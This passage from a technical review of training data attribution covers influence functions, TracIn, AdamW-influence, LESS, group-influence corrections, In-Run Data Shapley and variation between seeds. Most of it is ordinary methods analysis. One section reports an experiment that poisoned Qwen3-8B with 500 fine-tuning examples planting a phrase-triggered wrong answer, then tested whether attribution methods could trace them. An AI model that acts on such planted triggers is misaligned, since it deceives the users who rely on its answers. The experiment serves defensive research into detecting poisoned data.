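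They looked at the same effect within single runs of the two MNIST networks, where examples used late have a shorter horizon than those used early. Higher learning rates gave larger errors in the estimated parameters at every point in the run. The errors shrank towards the end of training, and the ranking of examples within a batch became almost perfect at very short horizons, even at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, where the correlation over all sampled examples was poor.

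For the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues also broke down the SGD formula's error by source. Once AdamW-influence had corrected for the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error came from misestimating the final parameters, and little came from the curvature of the query loss or numerical noise. Correcting for the optimiser removed a larger share of the error at low learning rates and late in training, where the first-order expansion is most accurate.

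Deng and colleagues attribute the misestimated parameters to the first-order expansion, but their calculation includes other approximations that would have the same effect. Replacing the Hessian with outer products changes how displacements shrink or grow, and ignoring some of the parameters adds another error. These approximations probably explain why the convolutional network's correlation stopped improving at low learning rates, falling from 0.791 at $10^{-5}$ to 0.767 at $10^{-6}$. If the expansion were the only source of error, reducing the learning rate tenfold should have raised the correlation.

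MAGIC's results also suggest that the linear approximation can be much more accurate over 100 steps than AdamW-influence is over 48 or 64. With the exact derivative, MAGIC's LDS was about 0.99 in three of the larger *MathaMAGICal* model's four 100-step windows. The scores are not directly comparable, because MAGIC's test removed groups of blocks instead of single examples.

### Estimating the error without retraining

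The size of the remainder depends on the example, so one can try to identify unreliable scores in advance. Deng and colleagues derived an error proxy from the second-order terms of the AdamW update. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the new error has a size of roughly

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\hat v_{t,i}}\left(\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}\;\|\dot\theta_t\|^2 + (H_t\dot\theta_t)_i^2\right).$$

The term with $\|\dot\theta_t\|^2$ comes from the changing Hessian and corresponds to the remainder $R_t$ in the derivation for SGD. The term with $(H_t\dot\theta_t)_i^2$ appears because Adam divides by a running average of squared gradients, which also changes when the example is removed. Both terms are quadratic in the displacement. Summing them over the run requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step and no retraining.

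To test the proxy, Deng and colleagues reran training without each of 4,992 examples in turn, using both MNIST networks at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. The Spearman correlation between the proxy and the true size of the parameter error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

This is a good result for ranking examples by reliability, but part of it may be easy to achieve. Errors are larger for examples used early, so an example's position in the run would already predict some of the ranking, and Deng and colleagues do not report how well position alone predicts it. The proxy also omits the constant that describes how fast the Hessian changes, so it has no fixed scale and cannot provide an error bar for an influence score. It does not give the direction of the parameter error either, which determines whether the error matters for a particular query.

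The tested version of the proxy adds up the errors without carrying them through later steps. This is reasonable for a 78-step run in which each update barely changes a displacement. In a longer run with negative curvature, early errors could grow very large, and the proxy would not include that growth.

### Single-step scores for Adam

People who choose training data often need only a useful ranking, and can avoid most of these difficulties by looking one step ahead. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to Adam for this purpose. Their aim was to pick examples from a large collection of instructions that would improve a language model at a particular task. The score of a candidate $z$ for a query $q$ is

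$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar\eta_j\cos\big(\nabla\ell(q;\theta_j),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_j)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the checkpoint after epoch $j$, $\bar\eta_j$ is the average learning rate in that epoch, and $\Gamma$ is the update Adam would make if $z$ were the next training example. The running averages come from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data.

LESS accounts for how Adam would scale a candidate's gradient, but it does not carry the resulting changes in $m$ and $v$ into later steps, and it has no Hessian factors. It also uses cosine similarity, which discards the size of the update. Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity because the gradient of a long answer averages over many tokens and tends to have a small norm, so a dot product would favour short answers. They acknowledge that this kind of score "does not permit counterfactual reasoning". *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction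 Selection* (2026) uses LESS scores as a measure of similarity between queries and candidates, which is a fair description of them.

LESS can still choose useful data. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 5% of about 270,000 examples that LESS ranked highest. The model scored 50.2 on MMLU, compared with 46.5 after training on a random 5% and 51.6 after training on everything. On TydiQA, a set of questions in nine languages, it scored 56.2, compared with 52.7 for the random 5% and 54.0 for the full data.

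LESS was much less successful when Li and colleagues used it to trace a planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with AdamW on 5,000 science questions, including 500 that taught it to give a wrong answer when certain phrases appeared together. The model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of test prompts with those phrases. For each method, they scored the training examples by their estimated influence on the model's raw output for the planted answer, removed the 500 highest-scoring examples and retrained. The rate fell to 5.3% with TracIn but was 81.3% with LESS.

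Adjusting for Adam did not ensure a better result here, but LESS also normalises the gradients, so the test does not isolate the effect of the adjustment. TracIn's result depended heavily on the choice of behaviour. When Li and colleagues used the loss on the whole response instead, removing TracIn's top 500 examples lowered the rate only to 56% on average, with large differences between seeds.

### How far ahead to look

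AdamW-influence can score a candidate over any horizon between one step and the rest of the run. Deng and colleagues use this to select data during training. At each step they draw a batch of candidates, estimate how much lower the validation loss would be $K$ steps later if the model trained on each one now, and train on the highest-scoring ones. With $K=0$, the score covers only the immediate update. A larger $K$ covers more of the later training but accumulates more error.

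The best horizon depended on the learning rate. For the fully connected MNIST network, Deng and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 2 to 25. Test error was lowest at $K=5$ with a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, at $K=10$ with $10^{-3}$ and at $K=25$ with $10^{-4}$. Since 25 was the longest horizon they tried, the best horizon at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ may be longer.

They also compared this online selection with offline selection, which scores the data using a completed run and then retrains on the best examples. The table shows perplexity on TydiQA after fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on part of the Tulu 3 instruction dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Online selection used $K=2$.

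| Selection method | All parameters, half the data kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Matching the optimiser improved online selection in all four columns. The advantage of online over offline selection is clearest when half the data is discarded. When 80% is kept, the differences of 0.006 and 0.013 are smaller than the variation between runs.

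Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage of online selection to the smaller error of a short horizon. That probably contributes, but online selection also scores each candidate for the current model, while offline scores describe an earlier run on different data. The sweep over $K$ on MNIST separates the two explanations by varying the horizon and keeping everything else about the selection the same. It supports their account for horizons of up to 25 steps.

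## Do the effects of single examples add up for groups?

People who delete a data source or choose a training set act on many examples at once. A first-order estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores, because the linear part of a Taylor expansion has a separate term for each example. The next part has a term for every pair:

$$f(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{1}_S) - f(\mathbf{1}) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

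A group of 100 examples has 100 first-order terms and 10,000 second-order ones, so an error that hardly matters for one example can be large for a group.

A sum of scores also cannot show how examples interact. Suppose two copies of a document teach a model the same fact. The query loss is 0.5 if the model trains on either copy or both, and 2.0 if it trains on neither. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both raises the loss by 1.5. Now suppose the model needs two different documents to answer a question. Removing either one raises the loss from 0.5 to 2.0, and removing the other as well doesn't raise it further. The individual effects add up to 3.0, twice the true effect of removing both. Both sums are wrong even though the individual effects are exact, so better scores for single examples would not solve the problem.

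### The mean of n numbers

Fitting a mean by least squares shows how the error grows with the size of the group. Let $n$ numbers have mean $\theta$, and remove $k$ of them whose own mean is $m$. The mean changes by

$$\frac{n\theta - km}{n-k} - \theta = \frac{k(\theta - m)}{n-k}.$$

The first-order estimate is $k(\theta-m)/n$, so the true change is $n/(n-k)$ times the estimate. The estimate is 99% of the true change when 1% of the numbers are missing, 90% when 10% are missing, and half when half are missing. It falls short because it divides by $n$, although only $n-k$ numbers remain.

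The factor $n/(n-k)$ is the same for every group of $k$ numbers, so the estimate ranks groups of equal size perfectly, even when half the data is removed. It can misrank groups of different sizes. For example, if the estimated effect is 1.0 for removing a tenth of the numbers and 0.9 for removing half, the true effects are 1.11 and 1.8. MAGIC also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, although networks do not follow this formula.

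### Group effects in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, similarly found that predictions on real data ranked groups well but estimated the size of their effects poorly. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They mostly chose groups of similar examples, such as clusters or examples with large influence on the same query, because random groups tend to change a model little. They then retrained without each group. The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were often far too small.

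The pattern also appeared in groups that arose naturally. In a dataset where automatic rules had labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases, the predictions ranked the rules' effects on the overall test loss almost perfectly. For crowdworkers who had written sentence pairs for a language test, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

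To explain the underestimation, Koh and colleagues compared influence functions with a single Newton step on the remaining data. Let $g_S$ and $H_S$ be the sums of the group's gradients and Hessians at the trained parameters, and $nH$ the Hessian of the summed training loss. The two estimates of the displacement are

$$\delta_{\text{IF}} = (nH)^{-1}g_S, \qquad \delta_{\text{Newton}} = (nH - H_S)^{-1}g_S.$$

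The Newton step subtracts the group's own curvature from the Hessian, which makes the displacement larger. It is exact for the mean, where $nH = n$ and $H_S = k$, and its estimates were close to the measured effects on most of the datasets. But it requires a new matrix inverse for every group.

When the group consists of $k$ copies of one example, the Newton step's predicted change in a linear model's output is $1/(1-kh)$ times the influence estimate. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which is roughly its share of the curvature in its own direction. For the mean, $h = 1/n$, so the factor is again $n/(n-k)$. If few other examples constrain the same direction, $kh$ can be close to 1, which makes the factor very large.

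Because the factor can differ greatly between groups, the influence estimate is not guaranteed to rank groups well. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets where the influence estimate and the Newton step were barely correlated or had opposite signs. They could not explain why the correlation was so much stronger on real data, and they left open whether this would also hold for neural networks.

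### Correcting the displacement

*Rescaled influence functions* are an inexpensive way to recover part of what the Newton step adds. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compute a separate Newton step for each example and add up the results:

$$\delta_{\text{RIF}} = \sum_{i\in S}(nH - H_i)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

In logistic regression, the rescaling only requires dividing each example's usual influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. This added negligible computing time in the experiments, which used logistic regressions to classify images, text and sounds from features computed by fixed models. Between 0.1% and 5% of the examples were removed. The rescaled estimates came close to the effects of retraining, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. The difference was largest when the model had about as many parameters as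 training examples, or more. With plenty of data or strong regularisation, the two methods agreed.

Rescaling corrects each example's own score but doesn't account for interactions between pairs of examples. For the mean of 100 numbers, it multiplies every score by $100/99$, so when half the numbers are missing, it predicts 50.5% of the change instead of 50%. Its accuracy in the experiments therefore depends on different examples constraining mostly different directions, which Rubinstein and Hopkins also assume in their theoretical analysis.

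Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, do include pairs. They expand the optimum to second order in the weight change. Let $p = k/n$ be the share of the data removed and $\bar H_S = H_S/k$ the group's average Hessian. Their displacement is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\left[\mathbf{I} + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(H^{-1}\bar H_S - \mathbf{I}\right)\right]\delta_{\text{IF}}.$$

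The factor $1/(1-p)$ equals the $n/(n-k)$ from the example about the mean. The next term increases the displacement in directions where the group has more curvature than the average example, and is zero where the two are equal. Basu and colleagues say the extra computation is one Hessian-vector product, but the result is no longer a sum of scores for single examples, so each new group needs its own calculation.

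Two duplicates show how much these corrections recover. Suppose that a dataset of 200 examples includes two copies of a document, that each copy supplies 45% of the curvature in one direction, and that the loss is quadratic. The table gives the displacement in that direction, with the influence estimate for one copy as the unit:

| Estimate | One copy removed | Both copies removed |
|---|---|---|
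| Influence function | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Rescaled influence function | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Second-order group influence | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| True displacement | 1.8 | 20.0 |

If one copy is removed, the other still constrains the parameter, but removing both leaves only a tenth of the curvature. Rescaling is exact for a single copy but does not account for the interaction between the two, and the second-order formula includes only the first of many correction terms.

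On logistic regression, the second-order estimate improved most on the first-order estimate when the group was large. With half of the MNIST training examples removed, its correlation with the results of retraining was over 55% higher. With groups drawn from one class, the correlation was at least 15% higher at every group size. For a neural network with two hidden layers, both estimates were much too small and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, though the second-order estimate was marginally better.

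### Correcting the query loss

A first-order estimate can still be wrong with the exact displacement if the query loss curves along the way. In the first section, the data 1, 2 and 6 had a mean of 3 and the query loss was $(\theta-2)^2$. Removing the 6 changed the loss by $-0.75$, but the first-order estimate was $-2$, based on an estimated displacement of $-1$ instead of the true $-1.5$. Using the true displacement with the query's tangent gives $-3$, which is even further off. Keeping the estimated displacement and adding the query's curvature gives $-2 + 1 = -1$, which is much closer. Making both corrections gives the exact answer, $-3 + 2.25 = -0.75$.

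This also explains an exception that Koh and colleagues found, which is that influence functions did not consistently underestimate how much removing harmful groups changes the test loss. In logistic regression, the curvature of the query loss makes increases in the loss larger and decreases smaller. Removing a harmful group decreases the loss, so the curvature offsets the error in the displacement.

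Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct only the query loss. With $H_q$ as its Hessian, their estimate is

$$\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^\top\delta_{\text{IF}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta_{\text{IF}}^\top H_q\,\delta_{\text{IF}}.$$

Since $\delta_{\text{IF}}$ is a sum over the group, the second term includes a contribution from every pair of examples. For ten identical examples, it is a hundred times as large as for one. In binary logistic regression, a pair with similar inputs contributes positively if the labels match and negatively if they differ. Once $\delta_{\text{IF}}$ is known, computing the second term takes only one product with $H_q$.

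Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They measured the effects of removing groups of similar examples by retraining from scratch. Their estimate had the highest Spearman correlation with the measured effects in all six combinations, and in one case its correlation was 0.67 higher than that of the first-order estimate. The second-order term of Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and adding it to Heo and colleagues' estimate either changed the correlation little or reduced it substantially. Heo and colleagues argue that a network's optimum need not change smoothly with the example weights, so a second derivative of that optimum is unreliable.

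Their estimate still relies on the first derivative of the same optimum, so something else must explain the gain on networks. It may be that the query was the average loss on held-out data. Training lowers that loss too, so its gradient can be small by the end, in which case the curvature term accounts for most of the change. The improvement could be smaller for a single query that the model gets wrong.

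The pair terms are also useful for choosing data, because a list of the highest-scoring examples often contains many near-duplicates. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from the pool of about 270,000 instructions that Xia and colleagues had used for LESS. They picked one example at a time and lowered the scores of candidates similar to those already chosen. With $K$ picks from $P$ candidates, this takes about $KP$ dot products, or 3.7 billion here. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random examples, 61.2 for LESS and 57.3 for influence functions without the pair terms. That last comparison used the same pipeline, so it shows how much redundancy can lower the score. But on grade-school arithmetic problems, two methods that simply retrieved similar texts did better.

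### Dividing the credit for one update

The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each participant in a joint effort with its average contribution over every order in which the participants could join. In the duplicate example, whichever copy joins first lowers the loss by 1.5 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.75. Calculating Shapley values for a dataset normally requires retraining on a great many subsets.

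Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing the credit for each update separately. In-Run Data Shapley considers how much the query loss would fall at step $t$ if the update used only some of the examples in the batch, and replaces that fall with its Taylor expansion. The Shapley value then has an exact formula. With the sign reversed so that a positive score means the example helped, example $z$ receives

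$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top H_q\sum_{z_j\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t).$$

The first-order part is TracIn's dot product, computed at every step instead of at checkpoints. The second-order part splits the term shared by each pair of examples equally between them. Pruthi and colleagues had not found an obvious way to divide this term.

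Suppose a batch contains two copies of an example with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-a)^2$, the query is the same example, and $\theta$ starts one unit from $a$. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first-order score is 0.25 for each copy, or 0.5 in total, but the loss falls by only 0.375. Including the second-order term lowers each score to 0.1875, so the total matches the fall in loss.

Wang and colleagues add the query to the training batch to avoid computing a separate gradient for every example. The backward pass then produces the layer inputs and output gradients needed for the dot products, so first-order scores add very little to the training time. Second-order scores need another backward pass, which about doubles the training time. Both kinds of score require the queries to be known before training begins. The formula holds only for SGD. Wang and colleagues used it to approximate Adam,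 and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the derivation to Adam itself.

In a GPT-2 training run on the Pile, the first-order expansion predicted the change in loss at a step with an error below 10%, and the second-order expansion with an error below 4%. The added accuracy barely changed the rankings. For queries that heavily paraphrased a training text, the original ranked 32.3 on average among about 320,000 texts by first-order score and 32.0 by second-order score. For new texts on a similar topic, the average ranks were 145.6 and 141.6. With either score, removing the texts that scored negative and retraining cut the steps needed to reach a given test loss by about a quarter.

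A small correction is expected because a single update changes the model so little. Most redundancy builds up over many updates, but the second-order term covers only examples in the same batch. If two copies of an example appear in different batches, the earlier one usually gets more credit because the model has less left to learn from the later one. Like TracIn's scores, these scores also do not estimate how the finished model would differ had it been trained without an example.

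### Learning interactions from recorded runs

One can also measure how examples interact over a run by watching the query loss in earlier runs. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, fit a simulator that predicts the loss after every step from the examples in the batch:

$$L_t = \Big(\sum_{i\in B_t}\alpha_i\Big)L_{t-1} + \sum_{i\in B_t}\beta_i.$$

Each training example has two numbers for a given query, $\alpha_i$, which multiplies the current loss, and $\beta_i$, which is added to it. Suppose that training on two examples in turn halves the loss each time, from 100 to 50 and then to 25. Removing either example alone would raise the final loss by 25, to 50, while removing both would raise it by 75, to 100. The two individual effects add up to only 50, which is less than the joint effect of 75. TracIn's scores correspond to a simulator that uses only the additive term $\beta_i$.

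Fitting the numbers takes a linear regression on recorded losses, with no gradients or saved parameters. Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models 32 times on different subsets of a small pool, such as 64 examples out of 100. They used 20 runs to fit the simulator, two to set its regularisation and ten to test it. The table shows results for T0, a model with three billion parameters, on COPA (choosing a plausible cause or effect) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The error is the mean squared error over all steps, and the correlation is between the predicted and actual rankings of the test examples by final loss.

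| Method | COPA, error | COPA, correlation | RTE, error | RTE, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| TracIn, every step | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
| Simfluence, adding only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Simfluence, multiplying only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
| Simfluence, both | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Most of the gain in correlation over TracIn comes from using measured losses instead of gradient estimates, since the version of the simulator that only adds up the effects of examples already does much better than TracIn. Letting examples also multiply the loss raised the correlation by another 0.10 on COPA and 0.34 on RTE. The full simulator was less accurate in other settings, with a correlation of 0.38 on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

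These correlations compare rankings of test examples within a run, so they do not measure whether the simulator ranks training examples correctly. Some test examples may end with a high loss whichever 64 training examples the run uses. Predicting each test example's average loss from earlier runs would get those right too, but the main comparison does not include this baseline.

The simulator can represent the duplicates from the start of this section. If each copy has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the first lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5 and the second leaves it there. However, the simulator cannot represent two documents that help only in combination. If the first document leaves the query loss at 2.0, the simulator has no record that the model trained on it, so it predicts the same effect for the second document as it would without the first.

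## Does a score from one training run hold for another?

Retraining a network on the same data with a new random seed can change the query loss more than removing a training example does. The seed sets the starting parameters and the batch order. A score that is accurate for one run can therefore be wrong for another.

### How many retrainings a small effect needs

Suppose that the query loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that removing an example raises its average by $\Delta$. Train $m$ models with the example and $m$ without it, all with different seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For $\Delta$ to be twice that size, we need

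$$m = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 0.005, this takes 800 models of each kind, or 1,600 training runs. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, it takes 16 runs.

Matching the seeds can save most of this work. If each model trained without the example shares its seed with a model trained with it, $m$ is multiplied by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their losses. At $\rho = 0.99$, eight pairs are enough. But if removing the example makes the two runs follow very different paths, $\rho$ is close to zero and matching saves almost nothing.

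Noise also limits how well any estimate can correlate with retraining. Let the average effects of different examples have a standard deviation of $\tau$. With unmatched seeds, a perfect estimate of these averages would correlate with the measured effects at only

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/m}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, this correlation is 0.07 for one model of each kind, 0.58 for 100 and 0.89 for 800. A near-zero correlation in a test that retrains once per example is therefore weak evidence against an estimator of average effects.

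### How much scores change between runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared scores from runs that differed in one respect. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST and As from Bs in CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, with 800 to 1,000 training images each. They changed only the initialization, only the data order or only the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they then correlated the two runs' scores for all the training images. The table gives average Pearson correlations from four seeds:

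| Score | MNIST, new initialization | MNIST, new order | CoMNIST, new initialization | CoMNIST, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, by retraining | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| TracInCP | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.791 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

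The measured leave-one-out effects were almost unrelated between runs with different initializations. Of the 10% of training images with the largest effects in one run, 19% were also in the other run's top 10% on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, compared with 10% expected by chance. Within each run, however, each retrained model started from the same parameters as the model it was compared with. The experiment does not show whether an image really has different effects in different runs or whether removing any image disturbs training in ways that have little to do with that image.

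Cosine similarity was the most stable score across training runs, but this doesn't show that it is accurate. A score that reflects little more than the resemblance between two images will produce similar rankings in every run, even if the training images' true effects vary.

K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out effects are a poor standard for judging estimators, and propose a test with planted examples instead. They added a visual trigger to 100 training images, gave them the wrong label, and checked whether these images scored highly for test images with the same trigger. After averaging over 20 models, every method passed on MNIST, but only TracIn and cosine similarity passed on CoMNIST. Like tests that detect wrong labels, this test does not measure how well a score predicts the effect of removing an ordinary example. The instability across runs is better seen as a reason to specify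 the run or average over many than to stop judging estimators by retraining.

### Which effects stand out from the noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the influence of each training example on each query as a random variable. They used 150 images of three MNIST digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10, few enough to retrain with each example left out in turn. They trained ten times on the full dataset and on each reduced one, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models per dataset. They then used a t-test to compare the average influence with its variation between models. A small p-value means that the average is large compared with that variation.

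Initialization added more noise than batch order to leave-one-out effects in a two-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, the average p-value was 0.331 when the initialization varied and 0.025 when only the batch order did. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.692 and 0.487. The p-value also depended on the type of model. When only the batch order varied on MNIST, the average rose to 0.370 for a three-layer network and to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA, although the two had about the same number of trainable parameters.

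These p-values are better for comparing settings than for judging single pairs. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. Models trained with and without an example shared their starting parameters, which cancels some noise in the average influence, but the test computes its variance from all pairings, including those with different starting parameters. The test also treats all 2,500 pairings between the 50 models trained with an example and the 50 trained without it as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

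In most of the experiments, a few pairs stood out clearly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs, but finding them takes the same repeated retraining that estimators are meant to avoid. Variation in the estimators' own scores can hint at which pairs are unreliable, with less computation. In the MNIST test with varying initialization, pairs whose influence-function or dot-product scores varied a lot between models also tended to have variable leave-one-out effects. Cosine similarity was the exception, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident because its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effects.

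None of the estimators' averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effects in that test. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the estimators are poor approximations. But averages over ten runs may still be mostly noise, so even a good estimator could have shown no correlation.

### Explaining one model or predicting the average

Ilyas and Engstrom make the case for the single run by splitting the error of a prediction. Let $f$ be the query loss after training on a given dataset, which varies with the seed, and $\hat f$ a prediction made from the dataset alone. Then

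$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second. Fixing all the randomness makes the variance zero, so any remaining change in the loss comes from the data and is in principle predictable.

An audit of a deployed model needs this target, but computing it requires the original starting parameters, batch order and learning rates, as well as training code that gives the same result when rerun.

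Choosing data for a future run requires a document's average influence over seeds, not its influence in one run. Suppose that a document raised the loss on some query by 0.03 in the deployed model, but raises it by only 0.001 on average over seeds. The document was a cause of the deployed model's error, but deleting it would do little for the next model. Broader patterns may carry over better, as the patterns by data format did in *MathaMAGICal* when the rankings of individual text blocks did not.

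Averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds gives the average effect across runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that the reverse is impossible, because the average does not determine the effect in any particular run.

### What averaging gains and costs

K and Søgaard also averaged each score over 20 models and compared the result with the average over 20 others. On CoMNIST, the correlation for TracInCP rose from 0.710 between single models to 0.944 between averages. For leave-one-out effects, the correlation rose from 0.238 to 0.595 on MNIST but only from 0.004 to 0.007 on CoMNIST.

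Twenty models were probably far too few in that last case. If two single runs have a correlation of $r$ and their noise is independent, averages over $k$ runs have a correlation of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For $r = 0.004$, this gives 0.07 with 20 runs and takes 249 runs to reach 0.5.

Averaging scores over training runs cannot remove an error that every run shares. TracIn's average over seeds converges to the average credit for drops in loss during training, rather than to the average leave-one-out effect. When a method suits the quantity being estimated, averaging over a few models can help considerably, as it did for TRAK in the SOURCE experiments.

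Compute time grows in proportion to the number of training runs. MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one A100 for a single CIFAR-10 query, so averaging its scores over 100 seeds would take about 25 hours.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

An example can have an important effect on training without changing the average loss. Suppose the query loss is always 0.5 when the training data includes the example, and is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability when it does not. Removing the example leaves the average at 0.5 but makes the loss in any single run unpredictable.

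In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define influence as the difference between the distribution of models trained with the example and the distribution of models trained without it. This can be the difference in mean, which gives the average effect, or in variance, which rises by 0.09 in the case above. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the same case, this distance is 0.3 because every outcome moves by 0.3.

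The choice between mean and variance affects which subsets of the data rank as most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained networks without random subsets of the data, then ranked the subsets by how much removing them changed the mean and by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members on the concrete-strength data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give. Someone who wants training to give consistent results would need the ranking by variance.

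To approximate the distribution of models trained without an example, one trains several models on the full data and unrolls each run to estimate how removing the example would shift its final parameters. Adding each shift to that run's final parameters gives a sample of models close to that distribution, without retraining on the reduced data.

### When unrolling converges to an influence function

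Unrolling many runs takes a lot of computation, and a theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives conditions under which an influence function can replace it. In the notation of the earlier sections, the estimated displacement follows

$$\delta_{t+1} = (\mathbf{I}-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),$$

with the last term present only when the batch contains $z$. Suppose the run approaches a minimum $\theta^*$ with Hessian $H$. Averaged over random batches, the displacement stops changing when $H\delta = \tfrac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$. The solutions are

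$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}H^{+}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*) + v, \qquad Hv = 0.$$

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ and leaves the zeros alone. The first term is thus the influence function, and $v$ is a displacement along directions in which the loss is flat. The theorem states that, with probability 1, the parameters and the displacement together converge to the set of pairs $(\theta^*, \delta)$ of this form. It assumes that:

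- the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ are bounded, and change at a limited rate as the parameters move;
- the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, as with $\eta_t = 1/t$;
- the parameters and the displacement stay bounded during training;
- at every minimum, the gradient of $z$ has no component along the flat directions;
- the nonzero eigenvalues at the minima all exceed some positive number;
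- near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges uniformly and quickly enough.

The theorem covers only runs that end at a local minimum. If a run ended at a saddle point, the displacement would be expected to grow without limit.

The usual derivation needs strong convexity to guarantee that the Hessian is invertible and the minimum is unique. This theorem uses the pseudoinverse instead of the inverse and applies at whichever minimum the run reaches. Negative curvature can enlarge the displacement along the way, but the learning rates add up to infinity, so the run spends long enough near the minimum to erase any earlier displacement in the curved directions. A displacement along a flat direction persists, so $v$ depends on the history of the run. The fourth assumption is necessary because, without it, every use of $z$ would add to this persistent displacement.

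The two-parameter network from the first section, with loss $(ab-1)^2$, shows why $v$ may not matter. At the minimum $(1,1)$, a displacement of $(0.1, 0)$ is the sum of $(0.05, 0.05)$ across the valley and $(0.05, -0.05)$ along its floor. Further training removes the first part and leaves the second, which changes the output $ab$ only from 1 to 0.9975. But in a large network, moving along a direction that is flat for the training loss could still change the output for an unusual query.

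Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked both points on a network trained on the concrete-strength data. The query gradients had only a tiny component along the flat directions. The correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher at lower learning rates.

### Runs that change minimum

The theorem connects two derivatives, but neither necessarily predicts the result of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues infer that adding the influence-function displacement to each trained model gives an approximate sample of the models that training without $z$ would produce. This inference is reasonable if each run still ends near the same minimum when $z$ is removed, but not if removing $z$ changes how often training reaches each minimum.

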